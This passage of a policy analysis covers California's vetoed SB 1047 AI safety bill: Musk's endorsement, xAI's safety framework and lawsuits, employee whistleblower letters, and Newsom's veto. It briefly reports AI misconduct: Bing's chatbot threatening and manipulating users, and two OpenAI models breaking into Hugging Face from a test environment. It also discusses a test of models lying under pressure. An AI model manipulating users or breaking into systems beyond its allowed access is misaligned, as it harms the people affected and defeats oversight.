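The simplest explanation is that Musk meant what he wrote. He called for oversight of AI in 2014, and in 2017 he urged US state governors to regulate it before a disaster happened. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. These statements show that his concern predated both xAI and SB 1047, though they do not go back the 20 years he claimed.

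Musk's own business complicates this explanation. xAI dates its founding to March 2023, the same month Musk signed the pause letter. His support for restraint across the industry did not stop him from starting an AI company, though someone who fears AI may still want to build it, believing that others would do so less safely.

A second explanation is his quarrel with OpenAI. As Hetzner recounts, Musk co-founded OpenAI in December 2015 and recruited its former chief scientist, then fell out with Sam Altman and sued the company twice. He filed the second suit in early August 2024, about three weeks before the post. The timing fits this explanation, since OpenAI had just announced its opposition to the bill. But the legislative session was also in its last week, so anyone who wanted to influence the vote had to speak then.

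The bill's terms made it unlikely to cost Musk's competitors more than it cost him, though he might also have hoped that it would. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had written safety policies, while xAI had not published one and would have had more work to do. Writing a safety and security protocol (SSP) and hiring an auditor would not have cost much less for a smaller company, so they would have taken a larger share of xAI's budget. A delay for every developer might have helped xAI catch up, but xAI was about to start a very large training run itself.

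Musk also had a link to the bill's sponsors through Dan Hendrycks, xAI's adviser, but there is no public evidence that Hendrycks persuaded him to support the bill.

The available evidence cannot show how much the rivalry with OpenAI influenced Musk's endorsement, because he had reason to write the same post whether he wanted to reduce the risk from AI, embarrass Altman or do both.

### Investors and political allies

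The endorsement put Musk at odds with a16z, an xAI investor. Two days after his post, Ghaffary still listed a16z among the bill's critics. OpenAI did not change its position either.

Musk had also endorsed Donald Trump for president in July, as had a16z's two founders. Trump's party had promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI. By endorsing SB 1047, Musk was supporting stricter rules than either his investors or his candidate wanted, which may be why he expected to upset people. His support was useful to Wiener, a Democrat, because it came from the other political camp.

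### xAI's own safety framework

xAI had promised to write a safety plan three months before Musk's post. It was among the signatories of the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), whose deadline for a published framework was the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

That month xAI (2025) published a draft safety policy that applied only to "future models not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. According to xAI's dates, Grok 3 and Grok 4 had been in training since about September 2024, so the draft covered neither. 512 Pixels' *xAI Has Failed to Publish Final Version of Its Safety Policy* quotes a TechCrunch report that xAI missed the deadline.

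In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading developers usually publish with a new model (Fortune, 2025). If SB 1047 had been law and covered Grok 4, xAI would have had to assess the model before release and send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance soon afterwards.

xAI (2025) dated its fuller framework 20 August. That was six months after the Seoul deadline, according to Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. A revision followed on 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, in which xAI (2025) stated that the framework complied with that law. It set two numerical limits for releasing a model:

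- The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, in a test that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation.
- The model had to be dishonest in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie.

Neither limit is demanding. A model that lied in 49 percent of the MASK tests would pass. On the first test, if a model answers 5 percent of restricted requests and each attempt is independent, a user who tries 20 times has a 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64 percent, chance of getting at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is far from enough to build a weapon, but a 5 percent rate still gives little protection against a persistent user. xAI also allowed itself to release a model despite a poor test result if it expected the benefits to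 outweigh the risks.

In June 2026 xAI (2026) rewrote the framework around the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The new version omits both numerical limits and does not mention California's law. Some of its other commitments are stronger, as the comparison with SB 1047 shows.

| Subject | SB 1047 | xAI, December 2025 | xAI, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
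| Theft of the model | Protection even against attackers of the kind that states employ | Protection against a "motivated non-state actor" | A security goal that covers state-sponsored attackers |
| When risk blocks a release | Unreasonable risk of critical harm | Two numerical limits, with room for exceptions | Risk that xAI does not find "acceptable"; no figure |
| Regular review | SSP reviewed every year | Changes "over time" | Full risk assessment at least once a year |
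| Serious incidents | Report to the Attorney General within 72 hours | xAI "may" notify law enforcement | Report to authorities when the law requires it |

The June version of the framework is harder for outsiders to check because it dropped the numbers. Readers can no longer compare a test result with a published limit, as they could with the December version, and have to trust xAI's judgement of what is acceptable. SB 1047 would have required a more precise plan.

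### The lawsuit over training data

xAI has resisted another California AI law in court. AB 2013, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2024, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of the data they use for training. On 29 December 2025 xAI sued the state's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, over what it called a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025).

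The company nevertheless published a disclosure under the law, at the end of the safety framework it dated the next day. It described its sources in broad terms, such as public internet data and data from users, and did not name any datasets. It gave the size of its datasets as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". Anthropic and OpenAI were working to comply with the law, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026).

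*Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) describes the legal dispute between xAI and California. xAI argues that the law compels speech in violation of the First Amendment, that it is too vague, and that forcing the company to reveal trade secrets would be an unconstitutional taking of its property. California responds that the training data summaries are factual information about a product and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

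In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes him criticizing xAI for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California, heard arguments on 18 November. As of 28 November, the court had not published a decision and the law remained in force.

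Musk could support SB 1047 and oppose AB 2013 without contradicting himself. SB 1047 aimed to prevent disasters, and it let developers remove trade secrets from the plans they published. AB 2013 concerns the origin of training data and has no clause allowing developers to withhold trade secrets. xAI made a similar distinction in July 2025, when it agreed to sign the safety chapter of the EU's code but criticized the copyright provisions as overreach.

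The free-speech argument could more easily extend beyond training data. SB 1047 would also have required developers to publish information about their models, and SB 53 does require it. If the courts accept that a state needs an exceptionally strong reason to demand such disclosures, other companies could use the same argument against safety laws. In *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) considers AB 2013 modest on its face but the case worth following for the constitutional arguments it previews.

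xAI sued two other states in 2026. In April it challenged Colorado's AI Act, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes, and in July it challenged Minnesota's ban on tools that create fake nude images of real people. A federal appeals court temporarily blocked the Minnesota law in October, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

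### Support for a slowdown in 2026

In September 2026 Musk again backed restraint across the industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay arguing that developers must slow how quickly they improve their models. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Amodei feared models would begin to improve themselves faster than companies could learn to control them. Musk's response appears in the headline of Bates (2026), *'Dario is right'*.

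This time Musk was on the same side as Altman, so hostility to OpenAI cannot explain his position. Self-interest still might, because a slower pace would give xAI time to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI. But Musk had supported a pause in March 2023, when xAI had no model to protect, and he has supported collective limits more consistently than xAI has met its own safety deadlines. A developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals, while a law or a general agreement restrains them too. That does not excuse the late safety framework, since publishing one on time would have put xAI at little disadvantage.

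## Employees who supported the bill against their employers

OpenAI, Google and Meta all opposed SB 1047, but some of their employees publicly supported it. Former employees, who had more freedom to speak, wrote to the governor and legislative leaders. Staff first influenced the bill in June 2024, when a letter about confidentiality agreements led legislators to widen its whistleblower clause.

### The Right to Warn letter

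In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI pressured departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, promises not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, worth up to millions of dollars. OpenAI later said it had removed these terms. In July, according to The Markup, a group of former employees asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of financial markets, to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements.

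On 4 June, thirteen people published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. TIME counted eleven current or former employees of OpenAI and two of Google DeepMind among the signers. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was the only current employee of either company to sign by name.

The signers argued that AI companies know much about the dangers of their models and the quality of their safeguards, but have only weak duties to tell governments and no duty to tell the public. Employees could fill that gap, but their confidentiality agreements allowed them to raise concerns only with the company. The signers asked companies to accept four principles, only some of which the final text of SB 1047 would have imposed. Their letter did not mention the bill or ask for a new law.

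| What the letter asked of companies | What SB 1047 would have required |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and no loss of earned shares for such criticism | No agreement could block a report to the Attorney General or Labor Commissioner; public criticism had no protection |
| An anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation | An anonymous channel inside the company; no independent organisation |
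| Freedom to raise concerns with the public, the board, regulators or an independent organisation, while protecting trade secrets | Protection for reports to the two state offices |
| No retaliation for publishing confidential information about risks after other routes have failed | No protection |

The bill already had a whistleblower clause when the letter appeared. Wiener told the Assembly's privacy committee on 18 June that such protections had been in it "since the very beginning", according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2024). The clause was narrower at that point, protecting employees who told the Attorney General that a developer was breaking the bill's rules.

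The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection opened its analysis for that hearing with three paragraphs from the Right to Warn letter. It also recorded Wiener's promise to work with the Assembly Judiciary Committee to expand the whistleblower protections. By 3 July the bill also protected reports that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law.

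Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the Democrat who chaired the privacy committee, told The Markup that she helped add the protections because people in the industry felt silenced by punitive non-disclosure agreements. She wanted the protections to cover more than known risks, since AI systems might cause harms that nobody could yet predict. The letter clearly influenced the committee, and Vox's report on OpenAI's exit terms, which Bauer-Kahan's explanation echoes, probably did too.

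### Dangers that break no law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the research institute LawAI, explains its two main limits. The law protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is illegal, but not those who report a danger that is legal. It also excludes contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test models for dangerous abilities. New York's law is broader because it also protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety.

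Suppose an engineer in 2024 saw test results suggesting that a new model could help people make a biological weapon, and the company decided to release it anyway. No state or federal statute required the company to run those tests or act on the results. If the engineer told the Attorney General and the company fired them for it, they might have had no claim under section 1102.5, because they could not point to a law the company had broken.

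SB 1047 would have closed much of this gap even without the wider clause, because it would have made it illegal to release a covered model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The engineer would then have been reporting a violation of the law. The wider clause would have mattered for models too small for the bill's other duties to apply, and for dangers that remained even though the company had followed the rules. Employees also would not have had to work out whether a model had passed 10^26 operations before they could safely report it. In its July letter, Anthropic showed that it wanted to remove this protection for reports of dangers that broke no law.

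The bill would have protected an employee who warned about a smaller model, but it would not have let the Attorney General order better tests, because it did not require the developer to test that model. The state could still have investigated under other laws, alerted federal agencies or published the complaint.

The Markup notes that California's Silenced No More Act already let workers speak publicly about discrimination and harassment even if they had signed a non-disclosure agreement. Ifeoma Ozoma, a former technology worker who wrote a handbook for whistleblowers, co-sponsored that law. SB 1047 protected only reports to officials, not public statements, which is reasonable because publishing details about how a model helps with a weapon could be dangerous.

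California took up whistleblower protection again in 2025 with SB 53. In analyzing the bill, the state Senate Judiciary Committee called the need for stronger protection of experts who warn about AI risks "clear". The section now in force, which FindLaw reproduces, protects reports to more people than SB 1047 would have, including federal authorities and the employee's own managers. But it protects fewer employees. According to LawAI, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious safety incidents are protected when they report a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law, and it is unclear how many people that includes. Contractors have no protection. The risk must also be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

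An engineer on a product team who happened to see alarming test results would have had clearer protection under SB 1047. LawAI considers the fine for retaliation, at most $10,000 per violation, too small to deter a company with over $500 million in revenue, though an employee can also sue for damages.

### The letter from Saunders and Kokotajlo

William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo had signed the Right to Warn letter after leaving OpenAI, where Saunders did technical research and Kokotajlo worked on governance. On 22 August, the day after OpenAI announced its opposition to SB 1047, they wrote to Governor Newsom and the leaders of both houses of the legislature. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) said they had joined the company to make its systems safe and resigned because they no longer trusted it to develop them responsibly.

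They supported this with a list of incidents. OpenAI had suffered a major security breach despite claiming strict internal controls, and had dismissed a colleague partly for raising security concerns. It had supplied the technology for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened and tried to manipulate users. They also accused OpenAI of deploying GPT-4 in India too early, in violation of its own safety procedures. They acknowledged that none of these incidents had caused a catastrophe, but attributed this to the limited abilities of existing models, not to good safety practices.

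In an interview published by The Markup, Kokotajlo said that in 2022 Microsoft had made an early version of an OpenAI model available to a few thousand users in India without approval. He believed SB 1047 would have either prevented this or led an employee to report it promptly. Asked about his comments, OpenAI spokesperson Liz Bourgeois said company policy protected employees' right to raise issues, including with government agencies, but did not confirm or deny his account of the release.

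If his account is accurate, it supports his broader point that a company under commercial pressure may not follow its own procedures. But he was probably wrong about what the bill would have done in this case, because an OpenAI model from 2022 would almost certainly have been too small for the bill to cover.

The whistleblower clause might not have helped either. *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*, a summary by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, describes the clause as applying to developers of covered models and their contractors. OpenAI probably had no such model in 2022. Even if the clause had applied, an employee would have needed reasonable cause to believe that the model posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. The committee thought it possible but unlikely that GPT-4 could cause a critical harm.

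The bill would have been much more useful if the same thing had happened with a covered model. Releasing the model without the required assessment would have broken the law, and an employee could have reported it as a clear violation.

Saunders and Kokotajlo also answered OpenAI's case for federal regulation, objecting that the federal measures OpenAI had cited did not protect whistleblowers. Wiener's reply to OpenAI had not raised this objection. Saunders and Kokotajlo responded to the warning that developers would leave California by recalling that OpenAI had made a similar threat over the European Union's AI Act and had not carried it out. Sam Altman had said in May 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it could not comply, and withdrew the remark within days.

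They contrasted OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's. Although they disagreed with some of the changes Anthropic had requested, they credited it with raising specific concerns and then concluding that the amended bill was probably beneficial. They found OpenAI's complaints unconstructive and doubted that it had made them in good faith. Their letter gives a reason to doubt that OpenAI's voluntary commitments could replace a law, though it does not prove bad faith.

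OpenAI replied that it strongly disagreed with what it called a mischaracterisation of its position, and pointed to federal AI bills it had endorsed.

Kokotajlo did not think SB 1047 went far enough. He told The Markup that he still wanted companies to create a way for employees to report concerns anonymously to independent experts, as the Right to Warn letter had requested. He accepted that some worried employees would turn out to be wrong. Independent experts could have helped a state with few AI specialists of its own by separating serious warnings from mistaken ones before they reached the Attorney General.

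### The statement of 9 September

On 9 September, with the bill on Newsom's desk, current and former employees of frontier developers published a short statement asking for it to become law. Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported around 120 signers, while Tech.co's *AI Workers Rebel Against Employers to Back Safety Bill* reported 113. The numbers may differ because people added their names during the day. The bill's sponsors later counted more than 120.

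The signers wrote that the most powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and wider access to biological weapons. They considered it "feasible and appropriate" for frontier companies to test whether their models could cause severe harm and to put reasonable safeguards in place. They called the bill "a meaningful step forward". In the passages the two outlets quote, the signers do not defend the disputed details, such as the 72-hour deadline or the duties concerning altered copies of open-weight models.

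Tech.co quotes a breakdown by the San Francisco Standard, according to which 37 signers worked for companies that opposed the bill:

| Employer | Signers |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 19 |
| OpenAI | 15 |
| Meta | 3 |

Some people signed anonymously, but neither Tech.co nor Axios reports how many. The best-known signatories were Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023; Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling future superhuman systems; Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic; and Rob Keele, head of legal at xAI. Saunders and Kokotajlo also signed.

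None of these six worked for a company that opposed the bill. Leike had moved to Anthropic, which did not oppose it, and xAI's owner, Elon Musk, had endorsed it. The 37 current employees of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta, about a third of the 113 signers, took a greater risk, though most were little known to the public. Former OpenAI employees who still owned shares may also have had something to lose, because the company had previously used employees' shares to discourage criticism.

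The number of signers is weak evidence of what most employees thought. OpenAI had roughly 1,700 employees at the time, and its 15 signers were less than 1 percent of them. Google DeepMind employed thousands of people and Meta about 70,000, most of whom did not work on AI. The signers had also selected themselves, and people who work on safety were more likely than others to hear about the statement and agree with it. But not signing is not evidence of opposition, because an employee who supported the bill might have stayed silent for fear of damaging their career, and many others had probably never read the bill. A confidential survey of all technical staff would have been much better evidence.

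The signers' experience is more informative than their number. Trade associations had called the bill's requirements unworkable and perhaps technically infeasible. People who had built and tested frontier models publicly disagreed, some at risk to their jobs. They were well placed to judge whether a company could test a model for dangerous abilities. They had less expertise in how a court would interpret reasonable care or whether the bill would discourage investment, which were also important parts of the dispute.

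A much larger group signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement published in July 2026 calling on the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that became necessary. A copy of the signatory list that a GitHub user saved on the first day contains 1,134 signers, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026). A day later, Fortune (2026) put the total at more than 1,200. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

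The tenfold increase in signers does not show that support for regulation grew tenfold, because many of the 2026 signers were agreeing with their own executives, while the 37 in 2024 were contradicting theirs. The 2026 statement also called for preparation, whereas SB 1047 would have placed immediate legal duties on the signers' employers. Even so, almost a quarter of the 2026 signers withheld their names.

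### Employees and researchers who asked for a veto

Opponents circulated their own letter to Newsom. By 16 September, *Open Letter* listed 228 signatures, including at least four duplicates. Most signers were start-up founders, investors, academics or engineers at companies that did not train frontier models. Three worked for a16z or its cryptocurrency arm, and one was a director at the Chamber of Progress, so the list overlapped with campaigns investors and trade associations were already running.

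Only one signer named OpenAI as their employer, one named Google and three named Meta. The OpenAI signer was Lukasz Kaiser, one of the inventors of the transformer, the design behind modern language models. Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, signed as a professor at New York University. Two people from Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train large models, also signed. One of them, Oleksii Kuchaiev, was its director of AI model alignment, which means making models behave as intended, so not everyone who worked on safety supported the bill.

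The roughly seven-to-one ratio between the 37 and these five is not a reliable measure of employees' support for the bill. Employees who agreed with their company's opposition had less reason to sign anything, because the company was already making their case to the governor. Both lists were also self-selected, since anyone who met the conditions could choose to join.

University researchers also disagreed about the bill. Ion Stoica and Joseph Gonzalez of Berkeley and Surya Ganguli of Stanford asked for a veto. Axios reported that a group of academics including Lawrence Lessig had called the bill a "solid step forward". In their statement of 29 September, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), the bill's sponsors (Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action) counted more than 70 academic supporters, including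 Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

The academics who opposed the bill were mainly concerned about open-weight models. In a comment on the *Open Letter*, Gonzalez predicted that the bill would end the open development that AI research, including safety research, depends on. Outside researchers do need a model's parameters for some studies, and few universities can afford to train a large model themselves. But researchers, like start-ups, could have kept using existing open models, and would have lost only future ones that a developer withheld. Ganguli wanted the state to regulate harmful uses instead, but that would have done little about a danger that a developer could prevent only before release.

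Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation of new technology, raised a different objection in the *Open Letter*. He expected companies to copy one another's safety practices because they would have to guess what courts considered reasonable care. A company that tried something new would risk liability if the new practice failed, so the industry might settle on the same methods and share their weaknesses.

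This is a serious objection, because a court would have compared each developer's plan with its rivals' plans. A developer that replaced a common test with an untried one would have taken a legal risk. But it could have reduced that risk by running both tests, so Chilson's argument is strongest for new methods that are too expensive to use alongside the old ones.

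## The governor's veto

After the legislature's final vote on 29 August 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom had until 30 September to sign or veto SB 1047. Trade associations, unions, film stars and parents' groups wrote to him, as did the employees who published their statement on 9 September. Before the bill reached him, several prominent Democrats in Congress had asked him to veto it.

### The letters from members of Congress

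Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, first wrote to Wiener on 7 August. In the letter, which the committee's Democrats published, she complained about missing standards and called the bill "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks". She thought it neglected existing harms such as misinformation, discrimination and deepfakes. She supported the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster, but asked legislators to put the bill aside for further study.

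Four days later, Wiener (2024) answered in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* that Congress often combines proposals on one topic in a single package, while California legislators usually consider them one by one. He listed nine other AI bills then before the legislature, most of them about deepfakes and other deceptive content. Newsom later signed at least five of them. Wiener also denied that his bill concerned existential risk, arguing that a new pathogen or an attack on the power grid could be catastrophic without threatening humanity's survival.

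On 15 August, Lofgren and seven colleagues urged Newsom to veto the bill. The others were Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their warning of "unnecessary risks for California's economy with very little public safety benefit". Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* reports that they acknowledged it was "somewhat unusual" for members of Congress to comment on a state bill.

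Nancy Pelosi also came out against the bill the next day. She called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and "more harmful than helpful", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). The American Prospect found no earlier case in which she had opposed a fellow Democrat's state bill during her decades in Congress.

After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and sent Newsom a copy. They welcomed the new public reporting requirements but still opposed the bill. To prevent attacks with biological and similar weapons, they preferred federal controls on the physical tools needed to make the weapons. They also argued that the bill would hardly hinder people trying to build such weapons, because someone could release an altered open-weight model in another state and Californians could download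 it.

Controls on laboratory equipment and materials would help even if an attacker used a model that no law covered, but they would not help against a cyberattack, which needs no laboratory. The point about downloads is correct for a developer with no business in California, but the bill would still have affected the original release. Google, Meta and OpenAI all did business in the state and would have had to assess their largest models before anyone could download or alter them.

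### Appeals from trade groups, unions and artists

Chamber of Progress and seven other groups objected in a joint letter to Newsom in late August, published by NetChoice (2024), that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse" and called the harms it addressed "entirely theoretical". They wanted laws that punished people who misused AI. They also objected that the bill measured training costs by average cloud prices, when large customers negotiate their own. That is a fair criticism of the definition, but it would have mattered only for models with training costs close to $100 million, and the bill allowed developers to use a reasonable estimate.

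On 30 August, SIIA and CTA also warned in their *Request for Veto of SB 1047* (2024) that the bill would weaken national security. A week later, the California Chamber of Commerce cited Newsom's May warning against chasing "a shiny object" and told him in its *Request for Veto* (2024) that SB 1047 was "precisely that bill".

The researchers' best-known appeal for the bill also came before the vote. On 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and legislative leaders in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* that the bill was "the bare minimum for effective regulation". Stuart Russell, who also signed, is a Berkeley professor who has long written about controlling advanced AI.

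In September the campaign for the bill widened beyond people who work on AI. ParentsTogether Action (2024) compared AI with social media and gun violence, where parents were "always playing catch up". The National Organization for Women joined youth groups and doctors at an online press conference that Wiener held on 17 September, according to the San Francisco Chronicle (2024). The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the California branch of the Service Employees International Union also supported the bill. Brice (2024) reports in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* that more than a hundred Hollywood figures, including Shonda Rhimes and Mark Hamill, joined them in the last week of the campaign.

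Actors had a direct interest in laws about AI copies of their voices and faces, but SB 1047 did not cover such copies. Their letter is evidence of how far concern about AI had spread, but not of whether the bill's tests and audits would work.

### What Newsom said before the decision

Newsom had expressed doubts about AI regulation well before these appeals. At a summit in San Francisco on 29 May, he said that over-regulating could put the state in "a perilous position" and that he did not want to "cede this space to other states or other countries". White (2024), in *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*, interpreted the remarks as a signal to Democratic legislators, who were then advancing dozens of AI bills.

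He was more specific on 17 September at Dreamforce, the annual conference of the software company Salesforce. On stage with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, he worried about a "chilling effect, particularly in the open source community", according to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024). He distinguished demonstrable risks from hypothetical ones and said, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He’s Concerned About ‘Chilling Effect’ of AI Bill* (2024) reports that he called some of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical". He signed several bills against deceptive deepfakes during the event.

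The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) quotes Governor Gavin Newsom on feeling "a deep sense of responsibility" to address the more extreme concerns about AI, which he said even its strongest promoters shared. Backstage, he had watched two AI leaders argue over whether he should sign the bill. He said the decision on a bill like this one "depends on who the last person on the call was".

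### The veto message

In his message to the state Senate, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that SB 1047 selected models by the cost and amount of computing used to train them. He suggested evaluating "the system's actual risks regardless of these factors" instead. He argued that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security" because it left out smaller, specialised models that might be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not anyone used the system in a high-risk environment, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

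Newsom also wanted any law to rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis", meaning a study of how AI's capabilities were developing. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe. He wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted" and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences.

The table compares his main points with the nearest arguments from industry.

| Newsom's position | Nearest argument from industry | How they compare |
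|---|---|---|
| Computing power and cost are poor measures of risk | California Chamber of Commerce: the threshold is both too broad and too narrow | Agreement |
| The public might feel falsely secure | California Chamber of Commerce: cheaper dangerous models would go "unchecked" | Same premise, but the Chamber did not mention public complacency |
| Rules should consider risky settings, critical decisions and sensitive data | Trade groups: punish misuse instead of regulating development | Both look at use, but in different senses |
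| A law needs better evidence about AI's development | Meta: no accepted benchmarks exist; Anthropic: best practices are unsettled | Partial agreement |
| California may act without Congress, even on national security | OpenAI: leave frontier safety to the federal government | Disagreement |
| The threat justifies action before a catastrophe | Trade groups: the harms are "entirely theoretical" | Disagreement |

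Newsom disagreed most clearly with OpenAI, whose letter had treated the national security risks of frontier models as a federal matter. He wrote that he disagreed with anyone who thought California had no role in regulating them, and that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act. The same answer applied to Lofgren and Eshoo, Pelosi's allies in the House, who had asked the state to defer to Congress.

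Newsom referred to risky settings, critical decisions and sensitive data. OpenAI and Anthropic raised nothing similar in their letters, nor did the trade groups in their requests for a veto. When the trade groups asked for rules on use, they meant penalties for criminals and others who abuse AI. Newsom's examples suggest duties for companies that use AI legitimately in sensitive work, such as a hospital that ranks patients by urgency or a bank that assesses borrowers. Colorado passed a law of that kind in May 2024, and many businesses disliked it.

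Newsom's veto message did not mention open-weight models, the subject of industry's most frequent argument against the bill. He had raised them at Dreamforce twelve days earlier, and Meta, a16z and the trade associations had all made them central to their opposition. He also did not repeat the claims about jail, kill switches or unlimited liability. He praised California as the home of 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies and worried about "curtailing the very innovation" that served the public, but did not predict that companies would leave.

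Newsom was closer to the members of Congress than to any company on the need for evidence. Lofgren had written that much of the bill lacked "a sound evidentiary basis". Anthropic also thought the science was unsettled, but saw this as a reason for developers to start publishing safety plans at once.

### Whether a rule based on use would have caught the harms

A developer might spend $300 million training a general-purpose chatbot and sell it for basic tasks such as drafting emails and summarising documents. A customer might then ask it for help making a pathogen more contagious. This use involves no high-risk environment, critical decisions or sensitive data, so a rule that depended on those conditions would have required nothing of the developer. SB 1047 would have required the developer to test before release whether the model could give this help, because the model's size made that plausible.

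The same difficulty arises for each of the bill's main critical harms:

- *Weapons that cause mass casualties.* The attacker chooses the use and has every reason to hide it. A law can forbid the use, but criminal law already did.
- *Cyberattacks on infrastructure.* A use-based rule could make a water company take care with the AI in its own control room. It would not affect an attacker who used a coding assistant to break in from outside.
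- *Harm by a model acting with little human oversight.* A use-based rule would help if the model ran a power grid. It would miss a model that caused damage during a routine task or before its release.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. The break-in began in a test environment with no customer involved, so a rule about deployment would not have applied.

Mowshowitz makes a related criticism in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, arguing that if developers may build a dangerous system and the state then restricts how people use it, nobody can enforce the restrictions on users, "let alone on the systems themselves". This is too sweeping for hospitals and banks, which regulators already inspect, but it is right about anonymous attackers, who were the bill's main concern.

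Newsom was also wrong to treat size and actual risk as alternatives. Nobody can know a model's actual risk until someone tests it, so a law needs some way to decide who must run the tests. SB 1047 used computing power and cost only to make that decision. The remaining risk of critical harm then determined whether the developer could release the model. The developer of a very large but harmless model, such as one that only forecast the weather, would have had to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but the bill would not have blocked the model's release.

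His warning about small models is much stronger. A specialised model trained on biological data might help to design a pathogen even if its training used a tiny fraction of the computing power in the bill's threshold. President Biden's executive order had accounted for this by setting a reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, a thousandth of the general one. SB 1047 had no such exception, and GovOps could not have removed the $100 million floor.

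The natural remedy would have been to cover more models, but none of the companies asked for that. Anthropic had wanted GovOps to be able to raise the thresholds but not lower them, and the California Chamber of Commerce proposed no rules for the cheaper models it complained about. Sam Altman's 2023 proposal for federal licences came closest, since a capability threshold could in principle have covered a small but dangerous model. Lofgren and Eshoo wanted ways for small firms "to safely comply with the same requirements as large firms", but did not propose a lower threshold either.

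Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* called it "nonsensical" to veto the bill in favour of a more expansive one, which would have even less chance of passing. But Newsom did not clearly promise a more expansive bill. His complaint about small models implies wider coverage, while his complaint about basic functions implies narrower duties for large models. Brice understood that he wanted a law only for high-risk uses.

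Newsom's concern about a false sense of security is harder to assess. If SB 1047 had persuaded legislators that they had dealt with catastrophic risk, they might have been slower to regulate dangerous small models. But Newsom offered no evidence that this would happen, and his veto left developers of both large and small models with no binding duty to test them for safety. Stating in the bill that it covered only part of the problem would have been less drastic than a veto.

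### Polls with very different questions

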